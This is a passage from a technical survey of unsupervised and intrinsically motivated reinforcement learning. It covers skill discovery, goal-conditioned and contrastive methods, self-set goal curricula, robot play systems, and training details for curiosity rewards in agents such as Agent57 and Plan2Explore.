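Even an agent that exactly maximised the mutual information between skills and states would fail to learn some useful policies. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) studied this case in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*.

A policy can be represented by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. In a world with three states, these shares give a point in a triangle. The points that policies can achieve form a solid shape with flat sides and corners. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one best policy lies at a corner, and every corner is best for some reward. A set containing a policy for each corner would therefore include a best policy for every such reward.

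Skills that maximise mutual information always lie at corners, so each one is the best possible policy for some task. But unless the corners are arranged unusually, the agent can learn no more distinct skills than there are states, and extra codes produce duplicates. There can be as many corners as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. The ten-cell world has 34 states, so the agent can learn at most 34 distinct skills there, while the upper limit on corners is 3³⁴, or about 17 quadrillion. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a three-state world learned only two skills.

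An agent that simply picks its best skill will therefore do badly on many tasks. The skills are still useful as a starting point. Suppose the agent begins with a distribution of states ρ and changes it to ρ* after someone names a task. Its total cost is

(best possible average reward − average reward under ρ*) + *D*(ρ*‖ρ),

where *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far ρ* is from ρ. The agent chooses ρ* to make the cost as small as possible, and an opponent chooses the task to make it as large as possible. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the best ρ is the average distribution of the skills, which the agent can produce by picking one at random and following it. Maximising mutual information places this average so that its distance from the furthest policy is as small as possible, much as a town might place a fire station to shorten the longest journey.

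This guarantee covers the worst possible task, not the average one. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the agent can change its distribution of states directly, but a real agent has to collect data and adjust the weights of its network. They also assume that skills share no parameters, whereas DIAYN uses one network for all of them. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that DIAYN will speed up learning on a real robot.

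### Skills on physical robots

Skill discovery needs a lot of practice, which is slow and risky for a physical robot. *Emergent Real-World Robotic Skills via Unsupervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020) addressed this by changing DADS to reuse old experience. The researchers tested the new version on D'Kitty, a small, low-cost, four-legged robot.

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) introduced URSA, which trains a four-legged Unitree A1 robot without a simulator and uses a learned world model to reduce the real-world practice needed. URSA learns its own space of skill codes, but its designers built safety into the training objective. A varied repertoire is useful when a robot is damaged, because some of its skills may still work. URSA outperformed the methods it was compared with in three of five damage tests on the physical robot and five of nine in simulation.

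MOD-Skill, from *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026), also transferred its skills to a physical four-legged robot. The researchers want future versions to rely less on expert knowledge.

The most athletic results came from an agent that also received a task reward. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025), a simulated robot learned to cross obstacles while the training program adjusted the balance between trying different skills and earning the task reward. The researchers then trained it for another 5,000 steps with noisy observations and varied physical conditions to prepare it for real-world use. A physical A1 robot leapt over a 46-centimetre gap, climbed onto a 25-centimetre platform and crawled under an obstacle 27 centimetres high. The method needed no demonstrations or hand-designed sequence of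 lessons, but the task reward specified which obstacles to cross, so the skill reward was only partly responsible for the results.

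## Goals that agents set for themselves

An agent that sets its own goals can practise something specific, such as reaching cell 6 with the lamp on, without anyone having chosen that task for it. Researchers call such agents autotelic. Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Experimentalist*, use the word for an agent that generates its own varied goals and learns to achieve them. Training repeats a loop:

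1. The program chooses a goal *g*.
2. The goal-conditioned policy, π(*a*|*s*,*g*), tries to reach it.
3. A test decides whether the attempt succeeded.
4. The policy trains on the attempt.
5. The program updates its record of successes and failures, which can influence its choice of the next goal.

Each goal is a particular outcome, so the reward for reaching it resembles a task reward. However, the rule that generates goals and scores attempts is general and can stay the same in every environment. Designers still decide what can count as a goal, such as a position in a maze or an arrangement of cubes. In several of the studies below, they also supplied the goals and tested only how well an agent learned to reach them.

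### Hindsight relabelling

In the simplest version, the agent receives a reward of 0 at each step if the new state satisfies the goal and −1 if it does not. A goal can be a complete state or a single property, such as "lamp on", which any state with the lamp on satisfies. But an untrained agent almost never reaches a distant goal, so it receives −1 at almost every step and has little to learn from.

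*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) trains the agent as if the place where it ended up had been its goal. Suppose the agent starts in cell 3 with cell 9 as its goal, and moves right, right, left and right. It ends in cell 5, having earned −1 at every step. The program stores the attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with cell 5 as the goal. In the second copy, both arrivals in cell 5 earn 0, so the policy learns that moving right from cell 4 leads there. This copy is valid because the goal affects the agent's choices but not how the environment responds to them. The method needs a learning algorithm that can use actions chosen for another purpose.

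Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrated the difference with a row of bits. Each action flipped one bit, and the goal was a random pattern. A row of 40 bits has about a trillion patterns, so a bonus for reaching new states wouldn't help much. A standard algorithm solved the problem for up to 13 bits, and up to 50 with relabelling. A simulated robot arm also learned to push, slide and lift objects with relabelling, and the policies then worked on a physical arm without further training. For lifting, however, half of the training episodes started with the box in the gripper.

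*GCHR* (2025), a recent extension of the method, explains that the substitute goal can be the last state of the attempt or a random state that came later in the attempt than the step being relabelled. Early in training, these goals are states the agent can reach by accident, and they become harder as it improves.

### Contrastive reinforcement learning

Relabelling still needs a test of whether a state satisfies a goal, and such a test is difficult to write when two camera images of the same scene never match exactly. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) replaces the test with a measure of closeness learned from the order in which states occur. It trains two networks, φ and ψ, in the same way as C-TeC, and the score φ(*s*, *a*) · ψ(*s*_f) measures how well a later state matches the present state and action. C-TeC rewards a low score, whereas this method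 substitutes the goal for the later state and trains the policy to choose actions that raise the score.

With perfect training, the score is

φ(*s*, *a*) · ψ(*g*) = log *p*(*g* | *s*, *a*) − log *p*(*g*).

An action's score for a goal *g* is the natural log of one probability divided by another. The first is the chance of finding the agent at *g* at a random later time, with nearer times more likely, and the second is how common *g* is in the stored experience. Suppose the goal is cell 5, which makes up a tenth of the stored experience, a fifth of the futures that follow a move right from cell 3, and a twentieth of those that follow a move left. The scores are ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for right and ln ½ ≈ −0.69 for left, so the policy learns to go right without anyone having to write a reward or a measure of distance.

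### Exploration from a single hard goal

Goal-conditioned agents usually practise on goals of varying difficulty. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) instead trained a contrastive agent to pursue the same hard goal in every episode. They expected this to fail, because the scores for a goal are not very informative until the agent has reached it, and nothing in the method obviously encourages exploration.

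The four tasks were to move a block to another bin, put a lid on a box, insert a peg into a hole and reach the end of a spiral maze. Random actions never succeeded at any of the three robot tasks in 75 million steps per task. The contrastive agent first succeeded after an average of 9,329 attempts with the block, 3,197 with the lid, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. It did better than the same agent trained on a range of human-designed goals. Other algorithms rarely reached the single goal, even with hindsight relabelling or a detailed hand-written reward.

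In the robot tasks, the agent learned skills in order of difficulty before its first success. It learned to move its hand, then to nudge and slide the object, and then to pick it up. Some of its behaviour had no direct connection with the goal, such as punching the lid to flip it over. Agents that differed only in their random seed found different solutions. One pushed the block against the wall of the bin and flicked it into the other bin, while another lifted it and gently dropped it in. As each agent became reliable, it explored less.

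Liu and colleagues could not explain why the method explored so well, but they found that it stopped working when they replaced φ and ψ with a single network that scored the state, action and goal together.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later offered an explanation of how exploration emerges in goal-conditioned agents. It showed that, under an assumption about what contrastive training achieves, the policy maximises a hidden reward, ψ(*s*) · ψ(*g*), the similarity between the representations of the current state and the goal. At the start of training, all states have nearly the same representation, so they all resemble the goal. Contrastive training then has to tell visited states apart. Their shared features, including their resemblance to the goal, don't help with this, so they fade. Unvisited states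 keep their resemblance to the goal and therefore attract the agent. Once the agent reaches the goal, the states along the successful path have the goal as one of their true futures, so their similarity to it rises again.

Bastankhah and colleagues tested this using a table of state representations instead of a neural network. In the Tower of Hanoi, a disc-moving puzzle, the most visited states became less similar to the goal before the first success and more similar afterwards. When the table held a separate similarity score for each pair of states instead of a representation for each state, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. The exploration therefore depends on representing states as short lists of numbers that share structure, which can be done with or without a neural network.

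They also changed the representations by hand. When they gave a patch of a four-room maze the same representation as the goal, the agent detoured to the patch, even on successful trips. When they gave one room the opposite representation, the agent avoided it during and after training. This method could keep an agent out of a dangerous place without the need to write a penalty, but so far they have tried it only in simple mazes.

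Giving the agent a goal it can never reach could turn this into a general exploration method, but the evidence is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' maze, the agent headed for an impossible goal, got stuck and left many places unvisited. Bastankhah and colleagues gave their agent an imaginary goal in the tabular version of the four-room maze, and it eventually reached the far room.

### Deeper networks

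Most reinforcement learning networks have two to five layers, because adding more has rarely helped. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, found that contrastive reinforcement learning is an exception. They added shortcut connections between layers and other components that keep deep networks stable, then trained agents on ten simulated tasks with goals supplied by the environment. The score was the number of steps out of 1,000 that the agent spent near its goal. These are six of the ten results:

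| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant, U4 maze | 11.4 | 286 |
| Humanoid, open floor | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 |

Wang and colleagues summarise the gains as 2-fold to 50-fold. The gain in the last row is about 1,000-fold, but only because the shallow agent hardly ever reached the goal. The deep agent still spent most of its time away from the goal.

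Scores often jumped at a particular network depth, such as 8 layers for the ant in the big maze and 64 for the humanoid in the U-shaped maze. The humanoid also moved differently as depth increased. On the open floor, an agent with 4 layers fell over or threw itself at the target, while one with 16 layers walked there upright. In the U-shaped maze, an agent with 64 layers struggled at the wall and collapsed. With 256 layers, some agents folded forward and propelled themselves over the wall, while others sat on top and wriggled across. In *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning*, d'Oleire Uquillas describes the humanoid as catapulting itself over. The C-TeC humanoid also jumped over a maze wall, without any goal to reach.

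Scores in the U-shaped maze kept improving up to a depth of 1,024 layers. In the largest version, only φ and ψ were that deep. The policy had 512 layers because deeper policies made training unstable.

To find out why depth helped, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same data, which a third network collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. Depth therefore helped agents both to gather varied experience and to learn from it. A map of the scores in one maze suggests that deeper networks learned to account for walls. The 4-layer network gave high scores to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between, while the 64-layer network's scores followed the corridor.

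Extra depth did not help every method. Standard algorithms gained nothing beyond four layers, with or without hindsight relabelling. When contrastive agents learned from a fixed set of recordings, extra depth sharply lowered performance in two of three environments. It also lengthened training, which in the U-shaped maze took about 3 hours with 4 layers and 134 hours with 1,024.

### Breaking a distant goal into nearer ones

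Dividing the journey into stages is another way, besides depth, to reach distant goals. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) introduced C-Slerp, which places every representation on the surface of a sphere and learns a rotation that stands for one stage of progress. The program rotates the current state's representation repeatedly and checks how many rotations best match the goal. If four rotations match best, it calculates three waypoints in between, and the policy heads for the furthest one it seems able to reach. The program replans every few steps, usually with fewer waypoints as the goal gets nearer.

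Without external reward or demonstrations, C-Slerp learned to build towers of up to eight cubes when it could apply forces directly to them, and five with a gripper. None of the five other goal-reaching methods completed the five-cube gripper task. On the eight-cube task, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and random network distillation found no successful state in a billion steps. Versions of C-Slerp with a fixed number of waypoints also made little progress on that task, so the gain came from matching the number of waypoints to the distance to the goal. All the tests were in simulation, and the agent received exact positions instead of images.

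### Choosing the next goal

C-Slerp sets its own intermediate goals, or waypoints, but only on the way to a final goal that someone else supplied. An agent without a supplied goal needs another way to choose its goals. Choosing at random wastes time on goals that are already easy or still impossible.

One rule is to choose the goal on which the agent is making the fastest progress. This applies Schmidhuber's and Oudeyer's idea of learning progress to success rates instead of prediction errors. Another is to choose goals of intermediate difficulty. If *r* is the success rate, the score

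4*r*(1 − *r*)

is 1 at *r* = 0.5, 0.36 at *r* = 0.9, and 0 when the agent always succeeds or always fails. The ten-cell world shows where the two rules differ. The success rates below are invented, apart from the television's:

| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Progress | 4*r*(1 − *r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move from cell 4 to cell 5 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Walk from cell 0 and light the lamp | 20% | 50% | 0.30 | 1 |
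| See a chosen picture at the next step | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 | 0.44 |

Both rules prefer the lamp until the agent has mastered it. The difficulty rule then sends the agent back to the television, where it succeeds one time in eight by luck and never improves. This is the noisy-television problem applied to goals instead of predictions. Under this rule, a goal that depended on a fair coin would keep the maximum score of 1 for ever. Learning progress avoids this problem, but measuring it takes many attempts at each goal, because a success rate based on only a few attempts can rise or fall by chance.

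### Robots that practise by writing programs

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, use the difficulty rule in a system called RATs, short for Robotics Agent Teams. A language model writes programs that control a robot. During a period of play, with no task from outside, the system works as follows:

1. The model looks at the scene and proposes several tasks in words.
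2. The program gives each task a score and selects the highest.
3. The model plans the task and writes the code, and the robot runs it.
4. Other model calls check the result, diagnose any failure and suggest a correction for the next try.
5. If the task succeeds, the system saves useful pieces of the code in a library of skills. If it fails, the system saves a short lesson.

A task's score is its novelty multiplied by 4*r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the success rate. Novelty is the average of 1/√(*N* + 1) over the combinations of object and skill in the task, where *N* is the number of earlier attempts at each combination. The success rate is averaged over the skills the task needs and estimated cautiously, so that one lucky success does not make a skill look reliable.

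In one round of play, all the valid candidates were equally new, so their scores differed only by difficulty. Closing a drawer had an estimated success rate of 0.9 and scored 0.36. Putting a cloth in the drawer needed a skill the library lacked, and scored 0.19. Lifting a tissue box scored highest, at 0.62. It relied on a skill that had worked 5 times out of 12, and the cautious estimate of its success rate was 0.19. The robot then failed to lift the box in four attempts. The failures showed that it was not gripping the box at its centre, and the system proposed a new helper function to correct this.

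After 50 rounds of play, Zhang and colleagues froze the library and tested the system on new tasks. Success on LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated handling tasks, was 43.8%, compared with 23.2% for a simpler program-writing agent that had not played. On a second set, MolmoSpaces, the figures were 38% and 21%. Much of the difference came from the better system for checking and retrying, as a further comparison on LIBERO-PRO shows:

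| Practice before the test | Simpler agent | Full RATs system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 36.3% |
| Random tasks | 24.7% | 38.3% |
| Tasks chosen by the score | 32.3% | 44.3% |

Play with well-chosen tasks therefore added 8 or 9 percentage points, and random play added about 2.

The library also helped the simpler agent in environments where the system had never practised. In RoboSuite, a different simulator, average success rose from 40.3% to 49.1%. The largest gain was in lifting an object with two arms, from 10% to 34%, although all the practice had been with one arm. Handing an object from one arm to the other became slightly less reliable. On a physical robot, successes in two simple tasks with cubes rose from 24 to 31 out of 80. The difference is small for so few trials, but the skills transferred without any practice on the robot.

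The scoring formula is general, but it ranks candidates from a language model that had learned a great deal about drawers and boxes from human writing before play began.

### Steering patterns in a cellular automaton

Agents can also set themselves goals as a way of experimenting on a system that nobody fully understands. Cvjetko and colleagues' agent, CARL, acts on Lenia, a cellular automaton in which each cell of a grid holds a number between 0 and 1 that repeatedly grows or decays according to the cell's neighbours. Some rules produce solitons, compact patterns that hold together and may glide across the grid. Solitons are easily disturbed, and the same kind of random patch can make the best-known one change direction, dissolve, become a different soliton or spread over the whole grid.

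CARL samples a goal at the start of each episode. At every step it raises or lowers the values of a few cells, and then the Lenia rule updates the grid. CARL learned to create stable solitons under a wide range of rules, more often than simple hand-designed methods did. It also learned to change the direction of existing solitons with few interventions. People could guide a soliton through a maze by giving directions, which the trained agent turned into changes to individual cells. The policies also worked without further training under some new conditions, including new Lenia rules. Cvjetko and colleagues hope to extend the approach to more realistic biological models.

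### Judging success with a model

A program can check whether an agent has reached a position in a maze by comparing coordinates, but a goal such as "lift the tissue box" is harder to check, and researchers increasingly use a language or vision model to do it. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays three-dimensional video games from the screen image, with a keyboard and mouse. It first learns mainly from recordings of people playing. In a new environment, one model then proposes tasks, the agent attempts them, and another model scores the attempts. The paper reports that the agent learned new skills this way, including in photorealistic worlds generated by the model Genie 3.

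Since the score is the reward, errors in it become errors in the policy. Suppose the scoring model misclassifies a gripper in front of a box as holding it. The policy will learn to move the gripper in front of the box, because that is easier than lifting the box. In a system like RATs, the faulty code would enter the library and later programs would build on it.

Errors in the model's scoring also affect which goals the agent chooses. If the agent never achieves a goal but the model wrongly accepts half of its attempts, the recorded success rate is 0.5 and the difficulty score is 1. The agent will then practise most on the goals that the model scores least reliably. A mastered skill will also appear to need more practice if the model wrongly rejects half of the agent's attempts. Language models that write and mark their own problems face the same risk.

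Zhang and colleagues' system reads success directly from the simulator where it can. It treats a new skill as experimental until the skill has been used at least three times and has worked in at least half of those uses, and it hides skills that keep failing. This filters out unreliable skills but cannot detect a mistake that the checking model makes every time. Zhang and colleagues list heavy dependence on such models among the system's limitations.

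### Rewards for millions of generated tasks

The main alternative is to write a program that generates a vast number of tasks, each with its own exact reward. The best-known example is XLand, a three-dimensional world built by DeepMind. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues build each goal from simple relations between players, objects and floors: being near, being on, seeing and holding. They combine these with "and", "or" and "not", so a goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or to be near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent. The agent receives a reward of 1 at each step when its goal is true and 0 otherwise. The simulator records where everything is, so no model is needed to judge whether the goal is true.

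The agent doesn't set its own tasks, but the training program chooses them much as a self-directed agent might, continually adjusting them to be neither too hard nor too easy for the current agent. Stooke and colleagues found this much more effective than drawing tasks at random. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, which drew on about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds.

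The agents earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that they had never played. In unfamiliar situations, they often moved objects around until the goal was met, then stopped, even though they could not observe the reward. They sometimes used objects as ramps, and switched from one way of satisfying a goal to another as the situation changed. They became more cooperative with copies of themselves during training. DeepMind warns that these behaviours often look accidental, although they occur consistently, and that it is hard to tell whether the agents intend them. With about 30 minutes of further training, the agents could learn some complex new tasks that agents starting from scratch could not.

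XLand's rewards are exact, but they cover only outcomes that can be described using the relations its designers included. A bonus for novelty or learning progress can reward outcomes that nobody anticipated.

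## How agents are trained on these rewards

Most of the rewards described so far come from a model that is still learning, so the agent has to improve its policy while the reward keeps changing.

### The training loop

Whatever the formula, the program repeats the same steps:

1. The policy acts in the environment, often in many copies of it at once.
2. The program stores the observations, the actions and any task rewards.
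3. It trains the model that produces the intrinsic reward on this experience.
4. It computes an intrinsic reward for each step.
5. It rescales the rewards to a standard size.
6. It updates the value function and the policy.

The order of computing the reward and training the predictor can vary. In random network distillation, Burda and colleagues computed the reward first, so it reflected how unfamiliar an observation was when it arrived. Each round of training collected 128 steps from each of 128 copies of an Atari game. After 30,000 rounds, the agent had experienced 1.97 billion frames, because each action lasted four frames.

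### Why the reward keeps changing

A curiosity reward shrinks as the model improves, and it also shifts if the representation is still being learned. In their study of 54 environments, Burda and colleagues treat the shrinking as unavoidable and try to minimise the shifts caused by the changing representation.

The value function always lags behind the changing reward. Suppose the agent in the ten-cell environment earns the count bonus and stays in cell 8. On the 25th visit the bonus is 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, a value function that was fitted as if this bonus were permanent estimates the return at 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. By the 100th visit the bonus is 0.1, and the true return is only about 1. Until the estimate falls to match, the agent overvalues cell 8 and goes back to it even though little bonus remains there.

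How out of date the rewards become depends on the learning algorithm. Both of Burda and colleagues' papers use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an on-policy method, which learns only from experience the current policy has just collected. PPO goes over each batch of experience a few times, limits how far the batch can change the policy, and then discards it. The rewards are therefore never more than one batch out of date, but the agent constantly needs new experience.

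Running more copies of the environment makes PPO more stable. With 2,048 copies instead of 128, a curiosity agent with no task reward explored much more of *Super Mario Bros.* and discovered 11 levels. But more copies also produce larger batches, which would train the reward model faster, and the reward might fade before the policy learned to obtain it. When Burda and colleagues went from 32 copies to 128 in random network distillation, they prevented this by training the predictor on a random quarter of each batch. The reward then faded at the same rate as before, while the policy learned from four times as much data.

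Off-policy methods, such as Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, so they need less new experience. However, a stored reward can become outdated. For example, a count bonus saved on the first visit to a state is too high once the agent has visited that state again. Laskin and colleagues avoid this by recomputing the rewards each time they sample a batch.

Rewards are harder to recompute if they depend on everything that happened earlier in the episode, because a single stored step does not contain that history. Mohamed and colleagues say that C-TeC suits off-policy methods better because it has no episodic memory. They trained it with both PPO and SAC. Even with recomputed rewards, networks trained for a long time on changing data can gradually lose their ability to learn (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026, *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is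 an Integration Problem*).

### Scaling rewards and observations

Prediction errors vary greatly in size between environments and during training, so Burda and colleagues divide each intrinsic reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic return. If that estimate is 50, a raw reward of 5 becomes 0.1.

*DEIR* (2023), which introduces a reward for novelty within an episode, also subtracts the average:

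*r*′ = (*r* − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the running average and standard deviation of recent rewards. With μ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, a reward of 0.1 becomes −1. Negative rewards can give the agent a reason to end the episode early, the problem that DIAYN's constant term avoids. The rescaled rewards also keep roughly the same spread throughout training, so the bonus no longer fades by itself.

Many programs also rescale the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the value function predicted. In *DEIR*'s tests, this improved learning speed and exploration in the MiniGrid mazes. In Procgen, a set of randomly generated games, it helped early exploration but occasionally trapped the policy in a poor solution, so *DEIR* turned it off there.

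Random network distillation also needs rescaled observations, because its target network never trains and so cannot adjust to unusually bright or dark images. Without rescaling, the network's output might hardly vary from one observation to the next. Before training, an agent acting at random collects observations, and the program uses them to estimate each pixel's mean and standard deviation. The program standardises every image with these estimates, which it updates as training continues, and clips the results to between −5 and 5.

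### Discounts, endings and separate value estimates

A discount factor of 0.99 makes an agent look roughly 100 steps ahead, and 0.999 roughly 1,000. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Burda and colleagues got much better scores when they raised the discount factor for the game score from 0.99 to 0.999. Raising it for the intrinsic reward as well made the results worse. Yet agents trained only on the intrinsic reward found more rooms with the higher discount factor, and the researchers did not explain the difference.

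Normally, the return stops when a game ends. An agent with a purely intrinsic reward would then lose all future reward by dying, which could make it too cautious to attempt a difficult jump into an unexplored room. Burda and colleagues let the intrinsic return continue into the next game, so an agent that dies loses only the time it spends replaying familiar parts. Agents trained this way found more rooms. Hiding the ending also prevents it from revealing information about the task.

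The environment still restarts, but the return is calculated as if it did not. The agent therefore still benefits from repeatedly returning to controlled starting conditions, which Meinert and colleagues say makes learning easier.

The task return still has to stop at the end of the game. Otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat the process. To treat the two returns differently, Burda and colleagues estimate them separately and add the results:

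*V*(*s*) = *V*ₑₓₜ(*s*) + *V*ᵢₙₜ(*s*).

Suppose the ten-cell agent moves from cell 8 to cell 9, which gives a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. The training target for *V*ₑₓₜ in cell 8 is 1. The target for *V*ᵢₙₜ is the bonus for cell 9 plus γ times the intrinsic value of the cell where the next episode starts.

Estimating the two returns separately did not help by itself. When both returns stopped at the end of the game, a single estimate did slightly better than two. *When should agents explore?* (2021) uses two estimates in an off-policy agent and corrects each one separately for experience from older policies. According to the paper, predicting a second value can improve the network's learning in general, so a better score may not be due to better exploration.

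### Mixing in a task reward and fading the bonus

The right α in the weighted sum *r* = *r*ₑₓₜ + α*r*ᵢₙₜ depends on how the program scales the two rewards. In random network distillation, Burda and colleagues gave the game score twice the weight of the rescaled bonus. In a side test in their study of 54 environments, they set α to 0.01 without tuning it. The average score rose in four of five Atari games with rare rewards but fell in the fifth, *Private Eye*, from about 5,020 to 3,037. They ran each version three times and saw no large difference overall.

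A bonus that never fades can keep an agent from its task. In the ten-cell task, arriving in cell 9 ends the episode, so an agent with a large enough bonus would do better to keep wandering. If the bonus does not shrink by itself, a designer can reduce its weight on a fixed schedule, for example

α = α₀(1 − ρ)ᵗ.

With ρ = 0.00001, the weight halves about every 69,000 steps. If the bonus disappears before the agent has found any task reward, the agent has no reward left to learn from, so the schedule has to suit the task.

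### Agent57

Agent57 (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) avoids a fixed schedule by learning 32 policies at once and choosing among them. Each policy has its own bonus weight, α, and discount factor. At one extreme, α is 0 and the discount factor is 0.9999, which suits rare, distant points. At the other, α is 0.3 and the discount factor is 0.99, because novelty rewards are frequent. Agent57 builds on Never Give Up and was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human score in all 57 games of a widely used Atari benchmark.

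A selector chooses one policy at the start of each episode. It works like a gambler deciding which of 32 slot machines to play, a problem known as a multi-armed bandit. Half the time it picks at random. Otherwise it picks the policy with the highest value of

average game score + 1/√*N*,

where *N* is the number of times it has recently used that policy. Both quantities cover only the last 160 episodes, because the policies keep changing. In games such as *Gravitar* and *Beam Rider*, the agent at first favoured exploratory policies and later moved to ones that concentrated on the score. In *Hero* it favoured a large bonus throughout.

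Never Give Up used a single network to estimate the value of every mixture of task and intrinsic rewards. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues showed the weakness of this in an empty room where touching a coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The best policy for the task goes straight to the coin, while the most exploratory policy visits every square except the coin's. As the researchers increased the intrinsic reward, the single network had to represent very different values and had trouble learning the task policy. Using separate networks for task and intrinsic value made training much more robust. Removing this separation from Agent57 lowered its average score on ten difficult Atari games by more than 20%.

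The intrinsic reward was responsible for only part of Agent57's success. The researchers added the same selector to an agent without intrinsic reward, so that it chose only among discount factors. That agent beat the human score in 54 games and had a higher average than Agent57. The three games in which it did not beat the human score were *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye*, which are all hard to explore.

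Agent57 also needed a huge amount of computation and play. It used 256 programs to play the game and one graphics processor to learn. It beat the human score in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but *Skiing* took 78 billion, equivalent to about 41 years of play at normal speed. Its stored intrinsic rewards could become outdated, because the playing programs computed them once and saved them with the experience.

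In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) reduced the requirement to 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. Their agent, MEME, trains all its policies on every stored sequence, whereas Agent57 trained only the policy that had collected it. MEME also divides the errors in each policy's value estimates by their typical size, so that policies with large bonuses don't dominate the shared network. Changes to the network design and the update rule also contributed to the reduction.

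### Plan2Explore

An agent can reduce the experience it needs in the environment by practising inside a world model. There, it can also earn an intrinsic reward before it acts in the environment. An ordinary curiosity agent has to press the lamp before it is rewarded for the result, and by then the result is less new. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* calls this retrospective novelty. Plan2Explore instead looks for expected novelty, before the agent presses anything.

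The agent begins with a few episodes of random actions. The program uses them to train the world model and five small networks that each predict the representation of the next image. The exploration policy then trains on imagined sequences, and its reward is how much the five predictions disagree. The policy then acts in the real environment, the program adds the new experience to its store, and the cycle repeats. Because the world model predicts compact representations instead of images, the program can generate thousands of sequences in parallel. The researchers multiplied the reward by 10,000 instead of normalising it, which improved results in some environments.

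*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* tested the benefit of looking ahead by comparing Plan2Explore with a version that could plan only one step beyond stored experience. Both explored for a million steps and then practised each of eight control tasks for 150,000 steps. Plan2Explore averaged 644 points out of 1,000, and the one-step version averaged 259. Dreamer, which used the same kind of world model but received the task reward throughout, averaged 700.

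In a larger test with 3.5 million steps of exploration and no task practice, Plan2Explore averaged a score of 564 over 20 tasks, compared with 342 for random actions. But random actions produced more useful data for all three tasks in which a simulated finger turns an object.

### DreamerV3 as a common base

Keller and colleagues compared their 24 intrinsic rewards by building all of them into DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer that handles many kinds of environment with the same settings. The comparison depends on keeping different kinds of learning apart:

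| Part of the agent | What it learns from |
|---|---|
| World model | Observations, actions and whether the episode continues |
| Module that computes the intrinsic reward | The world model's representations of real experience |
| Exploration policy and its value function | Intrinsic reward in imagined sequences |
| Task reward predictor | Task rewards in real experience |
| Task policy and its value function | Predicted task reward in imagined sequences |

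To train a network, a program calculates gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Gradients normally also flow back into any network that supplied the input. Keller and colleagues block them at the world model, so the reward module and the task networks can use its representations without changing them.

With the block, an intrinsic reward affects the world model only through the experience the agent collects. Without it, the world model would learn to represent whatever helped predict the task reward, so the pretraining would no longer be reward-free. Without it, the reward module could also alter the representations its own reward depends on. Keller and colleagues remove the block on the task reward when few-shot practice begins.

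Fitting every reward into this base algorithm required compromises. Imagined sequences last only 15 steps, so Never Give Up's episodic memory covers at most those steps in imagination. Skill methods keep the same code for the whole imagined sequence. APT compares imagined states with the real ones in its memory but does not store the imagined states. A reward that does poorly here might therefore do better with the algorithm its designers chose.

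Pretraining took one million environment steps in the control tasks and five million in Craftax, far fewer than the Atari agents needed, but it used more computation per step. For each new step, the program trains on 512 stored steps in the walker tasks and 32 in Craftax. The Craftax model is also much larger, with nominally 200 million parameters instead of 12 million. More imagined practice does not always justify the extra computation, and it can even harm later adaptation.

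### Reconstructing observations or predicting representations

DreamerV3 learns a representation of each observation by reconstructing the observation from it. The representation therefore has to retain visible detail, including useless detail such as the picture on a television. An agent can instead learn by predicting representations, which avoids the computation needed to produce images. But its network could then make every prediction correct by giving all observations the same representation.

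Keller and colleagues tested two world models that guard against learning the same representation for every observation. NE-Dreamer predicts the representation of the next observation, and R2-Dreamer matches the model's state to the representation of the current observation. Both use a training rule that makes each number in the prediction vary with its counterpart in the target and discourages different numbers from carrying the same information. A constant representation fails the first requirement because it does not vary.

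In zero-shot tests on Craftax, the model that uses reconstruction gave the best results with curiosity and entropy rewards, while competency rewards worked better with the other two models. With the simulated walker, reconstruction worked particularly well from camera images with curiosity or entropy rewards, and R2-Dreamer could do very well from joint readings. These results do not isolate the effect of reconstruction, because the three models also differ in their extra networks and in the weight given to each part of the training.

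## Using what was learned on a named task

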